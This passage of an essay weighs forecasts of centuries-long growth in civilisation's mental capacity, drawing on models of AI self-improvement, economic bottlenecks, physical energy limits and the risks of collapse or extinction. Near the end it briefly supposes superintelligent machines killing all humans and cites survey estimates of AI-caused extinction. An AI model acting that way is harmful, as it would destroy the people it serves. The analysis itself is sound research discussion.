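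In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson answered that this worry applies only to a scenario he calls "foom", in which a single machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. He and Yudkowsky had argued about that possibility in late 2008. If civilisation as a whole speeds up instead, each generation lives alongside one only slightly more capable than itself. People today have vastly more power than their distant ancestors, but the conflicts along the way were manageable because neighbouring generations were roughly equal.

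He concluded that "soon" means little unless one says compared with what. A patient might not mind a cancer that advances ten times faster than expected if everything else, including the search for a cure, goes a hundred times faster.

This reply works well if everything speeds up together, but human lives would not speed up. A forager saw almost no growth in a lifetime. If world product doubled 17 times in 300 years, someone who lived to 80 would see it grow about 23-fold, and if it doubled every few months, the increase would be vastly larger. Hanson foresaw the objection that more generations would then be alive at once. He imagined a slow-growing world that preserved a few people from each generation in plastic and revived them over the next thousand generations, and asked why their presence should make conflict unmanageable. The society that revived them could probably still manage conflict.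 But the revived people would depend on descendants far more capable than themselves, which is the position Chalmers feared for humans.

The reply also does not answer Chalmers's first objection. Hanson asks readers to imagine 100,000 years of change in 300 years, but does not argue that it will happen.

### AI as an earlier arrival or an upward break

Hanson still held this view in early 2026, when he wrote on Overcoming Bias that most of the problems people have with AI are problems with the future in general, which AI may bring forward. Descendants have always become more capable than their ancestors, come to hold different values and won most conflicts with them, and he counts AIs as descendants. He does expect wages to fall sharply, to well below what a person needs to live on, once AIs can do almost all human work. People have become richer because wealth has grown faster than population,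 but the number of AIs can grow very quickly.

The idea that AI only makes growth happen sooner fits badly with his forecast of a centuries-long pause in innovation. If the economy would otherwise shrink, AI would determine whether it grows at all over the next few centuries.

AI also removes an old limit on the speed of growth. AI Impacts notes that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines can replace human labour.

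People who expect an intelligence explosion think AI will do more than remove that limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the workforce doing AI research, and the larger workforce builds still better systems. Such loops are common in technology. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on earlier chips. But an explosion needs a loop strong enough to keep accelerating without outside help.

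The idea equation shows how strong the loop must be. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) sets out a version in which A is the efficiency of AI systems and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of researchers that the chips can run, so N rises in step with A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = α′ · A^(λ − β)

where α′ is a constant that includes the amount of computing power. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises. If they are equal it stays constant, and if λ is smaller it falls. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the values used above for the whole economy, each doubling would take four times as long as the one before and the loop would fizzle out. With β at 0.5, each doubling would take about 30 per cent less time than the last.

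In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how close AI research is to the threshold at which progress keeps accelerating even with no growth in staff or computing power. In their model, this happens if each extra point on Epoch AI's benchmark index, their measure of AI ability, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents. Over ten points, gains of 15 per cent would make research about four times as productive, compared with about 2.4 times for gains of 9 per cent. They describe the estimate as rough and think the figure has been rising.

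METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has become about twice as fast is compatible with this, because it records only one rise in speed.

### Why the loop takes time

The equation treats every improvement as if it fed back instantly. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

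Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generation takes six months and makes AI 20 per cent more capable, and that each later generation takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Capability would then become infinite after 60 months, because infinitely many generations would fit into that time. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. Growth then stops accelerating after about 50 months, when capability has risen 22-fold, and continues at a constant rate of about ninefold a year.

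Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Revising the software around a model may take seconds, but developing a better way of training models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth will start at a steady rate set by the speed of human research, accelerate as AI takes over the work, become steady again at a much higher rate and finally level off.

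Until it levels off, this curve looks just like one of Hanson's growth modes replacing another. It would break upward from the steady growth of the past century but continue the longer history, in which growth has jumped from one rate to a higher one. The shape of the curve may therefore not settle the dispute between Hanson and those who predict an explosion. They also disagree about whether the gains would spread through the world economy as they came or build up first in a single project.

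### Thorstad's case against sustained self-improvement

Chalmers admitted in his reply that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He also reported a parody of the argument by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, and a “teaching explosion” would follow. Chalmers doubted this would happen, partly because a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching.

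The philosopher David Thorstad has the same doubt about machines. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He thought their design abilities differed relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since Turing probably had contemporaries who were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

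Thorstad finds a similar weakness in a model by Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as it grows more intelligent. Bostrom inferred this from the regular doubling of computing power, which he assumed took constant effort. But doubling the number of transistors had come to require far more researchers each time, so improvement was getting harder.

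Thorstad's general argument is that such an extraordinary forecast of growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that bottlenecks and physical limits are among the reasons it is unlikely. Another reason is that ideas become harder to find, whoever looks for them, because the difficulty lies in the problem. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, weather prediction and other tasks.

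The point about linear gains is the weakest. Ord explains that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in the odds. Both descriptions are equally correct. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had done so. METR's time horizon is now such a measure. But Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses.

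Thorstad is right that ideas become harder to find, but an intelligence explosion is still possible if λ is larger than β, because the number of AI researchers then grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty. The disagreement is then about the values of λ and β, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

Thorstad's demand for evidence that growth will last is harder to meet. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Ord goes further, concluding that no finite record of returns can show whether a process will explode. Two years of faster progress at AI companies therefore cannot refute Thorstad.

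Some of his critics reply by defending a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much better supported than the strong one and almost as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could substantially change AI's abilities in a short time.

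Hanson's forecast requires even less than the weak version does. Thorstad says that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But 350 years is still "within centuries", and Chalmers's hundredfold increase would take only about 230 years. The 2 per cent growth would have to last that whole time, however, and if the human population shrinks, AI researchers would have to produce most of it.

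## Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if mental capacity grows for centuries, results may not keep pace. A civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster still has to lay cables and wait for patients to respond to treatment, and economic bottlenecks like these already apply. Thinking also uses energy and gives off heat, so physics limits how far capacity can grow. Those physical limits are between about a decade and several thousand years away.

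### One slow task

Suppose a laboratory spends five hours calculating how a compound should behave and another five testing it in an experiment. With 2,000 working hours a year, it gets through 200 compounds. A new computer then makes the calculation a thousand times faster, cutting it to 18 seconds, and the laboratory gets through just under 400 compounds a year. The two tasks have become about 500 times faster on average, but output has only doubled. Even a computer a million times faster could not raise it above 400.

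Even this assumes that the people who used to do the calculations can run experiments instead. If they can't, output does not rise.

Economists call the experiments a *weak link*, a task that no one can yet speed up and that holds back everything that depends on it. Kremer named his version of the idea after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

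Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while all other tasks stayed as they are. The answer is

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of today's costs spent on the tasks that become unlimited, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, the scarcest task sets total output. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and an unlimited supply of one would make output infinite. In the laboratory, s and σ are both one half.

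| Tasks that become unlimited | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, 33% of costs | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% of costs | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, a hundredfold rise in output would require machines to take over tasks that account for all but about one part in 46,000 of today's costs. At 0.5, people could still do tasks that account for 1 per cent. The result depends heavily on σ, whose value is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between labour and capital as a whole, but no one has measured σ in an economy where machines do nearly everything.

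### How weak links slow an explosion

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), Charles Jones writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and may well speed up growth, but he uses weak links to question how soon these effects will arrive. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as one had in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

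American incomes kept growing at a steady 2 per cent a year even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Each invention may have only kept growth from slowing as earlier ideas ran out. AI might then do no more than keep growth at 2 per cent for another fifty years. In a 2025 talk, *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones called this the pessimistic view and said he was more persuaded that AI would change things profoundly within 25 years.

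*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, describes one of the article's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. Total output rises by 19 per cent, which fits the formula if σ is 0.2.

Those calculations hold the list of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which the list keeps growing, because automation helps people find new ideas and new ideas make more automation possible. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent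 by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The growth rate rises in both cases, though Jones wrote in slides for a talk in May that growth could explode but would do so slowly.

Long-run growth in this model depends on whether people always have to do the last few tasks. If they always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. At that rate, income would take about 140 years to double. In the slower simulation, the growth paths with and without this limit are almost identical for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures which path the economy was on.

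The simulations depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly machines took over different kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks in each industry and say when each was automated, which they call a “heroic measurement”. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation happened at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1. Such an error would not undermine the general point about weak links, but it could make the simulated dates wrong.

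### Forecasts from 2 to 100 per cent a year

Leaders of AI companies expect much faster growth than most economists do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100 per cent a year if they happened annually.

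The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collected these forecasts in order to reject them. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and expect it to continue, but they consider growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

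Their baseline sounds cautious beside the other forecasts, but it would be more than fast enough for Hanson's. An economy growing at 4 to 5 per cent doubles every 14 to 18 years. If the whole world sustained that rate, the doubling time would return to about the 15 years he cited in 2012, short enough for 17 doublings within about three centuries. These economists and the AI companies disagree about the next two decades, while Hanson's forecast depends on whether growth can last for several centuries.

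*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, points out that nearly all studies of AI and growth estimate how much more people could produce, but few examine what they would want the extra output for. It discusses three scenarios published by Anthropic, with growth of 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year. The fastest, which also has 12 per cent unemployment, is comparable to China's growth over a quarter of a century. But China was catching up with countries that already had the cars, hospitals and railways its people wanted. A rich country growing that fast would need to find new things worth buying.

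Researchers who expect explosive growth have added bottlenecks to their own models. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes three that Epoch AI added to its model of AI and the economy. One assumes, pessimistically, that workers who lose a task to machines never move to another. With all three in place, growth in the model still explodes at around the point where machines can do every economically valuable task. When machines can do 40 per cent of tasks, the world economy in the model grows by 12 per cent a year.

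That result looks incompatible with Jones and Tonetti's, in which machines had already taken over 81 per cent of tasks by 2023. The two models must be based on different sets of tasks, since the economy has come nowhere near 12 per cent growth. Jones and Tonetti's list covers work that people already did in the middle of the twentieth century, much of which machines took over long ago. The meaning of "forty per cent of tasks" depends on which tasks are listed, as does the meaning of "almost any task" in Hanson's original claim.

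*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. It forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, whereas the fastest case in Jones's newer simulations reaches 13 per cent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as serious constraints. A survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, partly supports this, finding that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

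More discussion has not brought the camps together. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by a self-described sceptic, reports that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. He suggests that the cause may be what people believed before they considered AI. Someone who starts from 150 years of steady American growth will want very strong evidence before expecting a break, while someone who starts from the longer record, in which the growth rate has jumped at least once, will need less. The two can reasonably make different forecasts after seeing the same new AI system.

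Economic results could eventually settle the matter. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) finds forecasts that AI will add between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade, and traces the range to three assumptions that people can already test. So far the data fit the lower end better. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity growth and that the recent improvement probably has older causes. But they did most of their analysis in June, when most firms used AI lightly or not at all. Electricity and computers took decades to change the economy, so Jones would expect a small effect this early even if AI later transforms it.

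### More capacity without much more output

Slow growth in output would not refute Hanson's claim about mental capacity. In the laboratory example, calculating capacity rises a thousandfold while output only doubles. In the second row of the table, machines can do a third of the economy's work in unlimited amounts, but people are only about 20 per cent richer.

World product barely reflects such gains, just as it barely reflects the gains in copying a Bible. In his 2025 talk, Jones said that the share of American GDP spent on computers had fallen from about 3 per cent to 2 per cent over 25 years. Computers had spread everywhere, but their price had fallen faster than their number had grown. The total therefore comes to depend more on the tasks that remain slow than on those that improve most quickly.

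Weak links are a bigger obstacle to the benefits Chalmers hoped for. A drug meant to prevent dementia has to go through trials long enough for some patients to develop dementia, which takes years however quickly someone designed the molecule. Better predictions could make trials smaller, or let researchers skip those that were going to fail, but they would have to be very reliable before a regulator accepted them in place of patients. A civilisation could therefore have vastly greater mental capacity for decades before it had cures for all known diseases. Conversable Economist points out that the cures that did arrive might still matter more than any change in GDP.

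### The energy needed to erase a bit

Capacity itself eventually meets physical limits. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what the cell held before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy, a measure of how many arrangements it could be in. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

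minimum heat per erased bit = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Current chips use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing a bit. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts and carries out about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, or about 240 million times the minimum for a single bit. But one operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum, which leaves room for efficiency to double about 18 times.

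Ordinary chips will probably stop improving well before that, because they also lose energy in their wires and through transistors that leak current. In 2023 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that chips of this type could become about 200 times more efficient than they were then, which is between seven and eight doublings. Further gains would require a different kind of hardware.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in steps that it could run backwards. Such a machine has no fixed minimum energy use per step, but it produces less heat only if it runs more slowly. In a typical design, the heat from each operation is proportional to speed, so the power a chip needs is proportional to the number of components multiplied by the square of their speed. With four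 times as many components and the same power supply, each component must run at half the speed, and the chip does only twice as much work. Hanson expects computers to move to reversible designs eventually. Computing power would continue to grow, but each improvement in manufacturing would add less computation than it does now.

Energy is no obstacle to a vastly more capable civilisation if engineers can build machines as efficient as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, which would be enough for such machines to run a trillion human-level minds, more than a hundred for every person alive.

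### Heat on Earth

At the current efficiency of AI hardware, energy is a much tighter limit. The 15 million H100 equivalents installed by January 2026 would draw about 10 billion watts, a little over 0.05% of humanity's energy use. If capacity kept doubling every nine months and efficiency doubled every two years, power use would rise about 1.8-fold a year. By about 2039, AI chips would then need as much energy as all of humanity uses now. Capacity will almost certainly stop doubling every nine months before then.

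Over centuries, getting rid of heat becomes harder than finding energy, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times what humanity uses. If people produced 1 per cent as much power as this from nuclear or fossil fuels, about 60 times today's total energy use, the heat alone would warm the planet about as much as the carbon dioxide they have added to the air so far. Solar panels add much less heat because they mostly capture energy that the ground would have absorbed anyway, but they can't supply more energy than the sunlight that arrives.

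Doubling every 24 years, the recent pace of world product, means 12.5 doublings in 300 years:

2^(300/24) = about 5,800

If energy use rose by the same factor, it would reach about 116,000 trillion watts, nearly as much as all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Unless that energy came from sunlight, the average surface temperature would rise by roughly 50 °C, before counting any effect of melting ice or extra water vapour.

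Hanson's three centuries of growth are therefore possible on Earth only if output grows much faster than energy use, which is demanding but not absurd. If energy use levelled off at 60 times today's, output per unit of energy would have to rise almost a hundredfold, or about 1.5 per cent a year. The United States uses slightly less energy than it did in 2000, although its economy has grown by more than half. This is partly because it imports goods that take a lot of energy to make, so it will be harder for the world as a whole to do the same. Moving computers that use a lot of power into space would keep their waste heat off the Earth.

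### Ten thousand years of growth

The same arithmetic gives a very different answer over a longer period. In 10,000 years, an economy that doubles every 24 years doubles about 417 times:

2^(10,000/24) = about 10^125

The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. World product would have to be more than 10^55 times its present size for every atom in the galaxy, and a civilisation limited by the speed of light could not reach most of those atoms in that time.

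In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky makes the argument assuming slower growth. At 2 per cent a year, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times larger after 8,200 years, which would require several of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy. He also cites a calculation that energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would match the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years and that of all the stars in the galaxy combined within 2,500. Light takes far longer than that to cross the galaxy, so growth in energy use would have to slow before then.

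Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, describes an objection from some readers that value need not depend on matter, because people could go on improving the quality of life through creativity without using more resources. This is a reasonable point about world product, which measures what people will pay and not how much stuff they have, but it is a much weaker defence of endless growth in mental capacity. Memories have to be stored in something and calculations have to take place somewhere, so a given amount of matter and energy can support only a limited amount of thinking. Better methods can get more out of each calculation, but they are very unlikely to do so by a factor of 10^55.

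Karnofsky adapted the argument from a post on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson has long thought that the present era of fast growth must be brief. In a 2009 essay he predicted that discoveries would eventually become rare, growth would slow almost to nothing, and population would catch up with wealth, leaving his distant descendants close to subsistence. He sees no conflict between this and his forecast for the next few centuries, and the two are arithmetically compatible, because an economy can grow 5,800-fold and still be far below the limit set by atoms.

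Faster growth would reach physical limits sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy could keep doubling every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20. The growth mode that Hanson once predicted, with a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, would require each atom to support an economy the size of today's world economy after six to ten years. Any such era would have to be extremely short or give way to much slower growth.

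### When each limit binds

The dates below assume that each trend simply continues until it meets the limit.

| Limit | Trend extended | Years until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips use as much energy as humanity does now | Capacity doubles every nine months, efficiency every two years | About 13 |
| Maximum efficiency of present types of chip | Efficiency doubles every two years | About 12 |
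| Landauer's bound | Efficiency doubles every two years | About 36 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth as much as added carbon dioxide has | Energy use doubles every 24 years | About 140 |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight the Earth absorbs | Energy use doubles every 24 years | About 300 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's entire output | Energy use doubles every 24 years | About 1,060 |
| One of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy | World product doubles every 24 years | About 5,600 |

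The table has no row for weak links because they have no date. They already hold back growth and will continue to until machines can do nearly all the essential tasks, which could take 15 years or far more than a century. Over the three centuries of Hanson's forecast, weak links and the Earth's heat are the limits that matter most. Chips will reach their limits sooner, but those limits restrict the amount of computation per unit of energy, so a civilisation that reaches them can still build more computers.

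## Catastrophe, collapse and deliberate restraint

Weak links and waste heat would slow growth gradually, but a nuclear war could end it in a day, and governments could deliberately stop part of it. Hanson and Chalmers both assume in their predictions that no such interruption occurs.

### Four kinds of future

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts long-run futures into four families. In extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, technology stops improving at or somewhat above its present level. In posthumanity, the human condition changes radically in at least one of several ways, such as average lifespans of more than 500 years or a large share of people with mental abilities well beyond the present human maximum. Only the second of these changes would support Hanson's forecast, because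 people could live for centuries longer without reasoning any better than they do now, and their civilisation would then be posthuman but not vastly more capable.

Bostrom doubts that a plateau could last, because something would have to halt technological progress. Physics is an unlikely cause, since its laws allow far more than people have built. Technical difficulty would normally only delay progress, unless it blocked every route to radical change, including biotechnology and AI. People could also choose to stop, but the halt would have to be worldwide, leave no country or underground group able to continue, and last for tens of thousands of years. They could not enforce it with tools such as worldwide mind control, because those would themselves transform the human condition.

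He adds that a plateau becomes less likely the longer the period considered. If the chance of leaving it is 10 per cent in each century, the chance that it lasts n centuries is 0.9^n, which is 35 per cent after a thousand years and about 0.003 per cent after ten thousand. Recurrent collapse similarly becomes less likely over time, since any cycle could end in extinction or a breakthrough.

This reasoning fails if the chance of leaving the plateau shrinks fast enough. If that chance is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the plateau has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Bostrom allows for this, and imagines a very stable political system that preserves itself through surveillance.

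Even if the reasoning holds, it offers little support to a forecast about the next few centuries. If a plateau has a constant 10 per cent chance of ending each century, it has a 73 per cent chance of lasting 300 years, and Hanson's forecast would then fail even if growth resumed soon afterwards. Bostrom also leaves out population decline, which could flatten growth without anyone deciding to stop it. When he was writing, forecasters expected population to keep rising until at least 2050.

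*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019), which Hanson co-wrote, uses a similar division. Civilisation may stay much as it is, suffer a catastrophe, go through a technological transformation or spread into space. Baum and his colleagues also think the status quo is unlikely to last, if only because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. They admit they may be underestimating civilisation's durability, but people living in a civilisation could just as easily overestimate it.

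### What earlier collapses cost

The palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC. Their officials had kept accounts in Linear B, a script whose signs mostly stood for syllables, and knowledge of it disappeared with them. According to *The Recovery of Literacy*, the next known Greek inscriptions are graffiti on pottery from 750 BC at the earliest, about 450 years later.

Greeks may have been without writing for less than the four centuries that *Closing the Gap* (Waal, 2024) describes as the conventional view. *Archaeology* magazine reports that Waal dates the Greek alphabet to the ninth or even the tenth century BC. Greeks may have written still earlier on wood or papyrus that has since rotted. They never recovered Linear B, the palace script. Instead, they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had kept writing, and it eventually reached many more people than Linear B had.

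Murray (2017), in *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, estimates that the population of the core areas of Greece fell from about 600,000 to 330,000 by 1000 BC. At her assumed growth rate of 0.3 per cent a year, it would have regained its old level by about 800 BC. Earlier archaeologists put the loss at 75 or even 90 per cent. Some scholars deny that the population fell sharply, and argue that people scattered into small settlements that left few traces.

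The West took much longer to recover from the fall of Rome. The Western total on Morris's index (*Social Development*, 2010) peaked at 43.3 in the first century AD, fell to 28.5 by 700 and did not regain its peak until the 1720s. The largest Western city shrank from about a million people to about 125,000.

Reading and writing declined too. Morris's Western score for information technology halved, from 0.04 to 0.02 out of 250. He thinks that by 1100 probably fewer than one Western man in ten could read. The score was back to 0.04 by 1200, about five centuries before his total score recovered. However, the drop was only two of the smallest steps on his scale, and he based it on thin evidence.

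| What fell | Peak | Low point | Peak regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek writing | Linear B, until about 1200 BC | No known texts | 750 BC or earlier |
| Greek population | 600,000, about 1200 BC | 330,000, about 1000 BC | About 800 BC |
| Western index, Bronze Age | 24.2 in 1300 BC | 22.3 in 1000 BC | By 700 BC |
| Western index, Rome | 43.3 in AD 100 | 28.5 in 700 | 1720s |
| Western information score, Rome | 0.04 in AD 200 | 0.02 in 600 | By 1200 |

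The rest of the world did not always make up for these losses. The Eastern score kept rising during the Bronze Age collapse, from 17.8 in 1300 BC to 20.7 in 700 BC. But China also declined after Rome's peak, though less severely, before climbing to 42.7 by 1200. The leading region's score did not exceed Rome's until the seventeenth century. The difference between Rome and medieval China is well within Morris's margin of error of about 10 per cent, so the leading region may have caught up by about 1000. Even then, the recovery would have taken nine centuries, three times as long as the period Hanson's forecast covers.

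### Rebuilding after a worldwide collapse

After their own society collapsed, the Greeks could borrow an alphabet because the Phoenicians still had one. Bostrom points out that every collapse so far has been local, leaving other advanced societies to carry on. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could leave no advanced societies anywhere.

Baum and colleagues consider how the survivors might fare. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000 people, so a disaster could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. The survivors would probably keep or regain farming, since they would inherit books, and much better crops than the first farmers had. But farming may also need a warm and stable climate. People had similar minds during earlier warm periods between ice ages, yet they developed agriculture only in the present one.

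Industry is a harder case because it has started only once, in Britain. China, India, Greece and Rome had advanced learning and large trading networks for centuries without industrialising. A society trying to industrialise again would lack the cheapest coal, oil and ore, but it could take metal from ruined cities, get power from rivers and see from the ruins that industry was possible. Baum and colleagues tentatively treat recovery and permanent loss as about equally likely once industry has gone. They also expect later civilisations to be smaller than the present one, mainly for lack of fossil fuels.

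Bostrom is more optimistic, and finds it hard to imagine a collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. Part of the disagreement is that he sets no time limit on rebuilding, while Baum and colleagues think it may be possible only during periods of a few thousand years when the climate suits farming. Neither view makes recovery within Hanson's few centuries look likely.

### A record written by survivors

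Humanity's record of survival alone cannot show how likely it is to die out, because no historian would be left to record an extinction. Suppose a thousand planets each had a civilisation with a 50 per cent chance of dying out in any century. After three centuries, about 125 civilisations would remain. If the risk were only 1 per cent per century, about 970 would remain. In both cases, the historians on every surviving planet would find an unbroken record of survival.

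Hanson's growth series has this weakness because it follows the human line that survived. Neanderthals had large brains but disappeared about 40,000 years ago, so a growth series for them would end at zero.

Some evidence avoids the problem, because local collapses and near misses leave witnesses, and craters on the Moon record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the 200,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes. They put it at probably less than one in 87,000 a year, or about a third of 1 per cent over three centuries, and found no sign that survivorship had distorted the result.

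The record of human-made dangers is far too short for such a calculation. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they had carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving to 2026.

Philosophers also disagree about how much survivorship weakens the evidence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. More observers exist now if civilisations tend to survive, so anyone who accepts the assumption can still treat a long record of survival as evidence of low risk. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but he discusses it in relation to a different question, whether evolution needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence.

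### How likely extinction is

Expert estimates of humanity's chance of survival differ widely. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put its chance of surviving this century at no better than 50 per cent. Bostrom warns that people who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it.

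The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament partly avoided this bias by recruiting superforecasters as well as specialists. After months of debate, the median specialist gave a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, counting extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential.

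These figures refer to different periods. The last column below converts them to three centuries by assuming that the risk stays constant.

| Estimate | Original figure | Over 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% in 500 years | 19% |
| Rees, 2003 | At least 50% by 2100 | At least 88% |
| Ord, 2020 | About 17% in 100 years | 42% |
| Specialists, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 21% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 4% |

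Constant risk is a doubtful assumption. Bostrom suggests that the next few centuries may be unusually dangerous, but that superintelligent planning and settlements in space could then make civilisation much safer. If he is right, the last column is too high for the estimates that cover only this century.

AI accounts for much of the risk in several of these estimates, including Ord's. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was about 14 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures.

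However, mental capacity could continue to grow after human extinction. An engineered virus that killed everyone would end the growth, but superintelligent machines that killed everyone would fulfil Chalmers's prediction. Baum and colleagues count a civilisation led by robots as a continuation of human civilisation if people built the robots, and Hanson regards AIs as descendants. The chance that humanity dies out is therefore higher than the chance that extinction stops the trend.

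### Technologies that people held back

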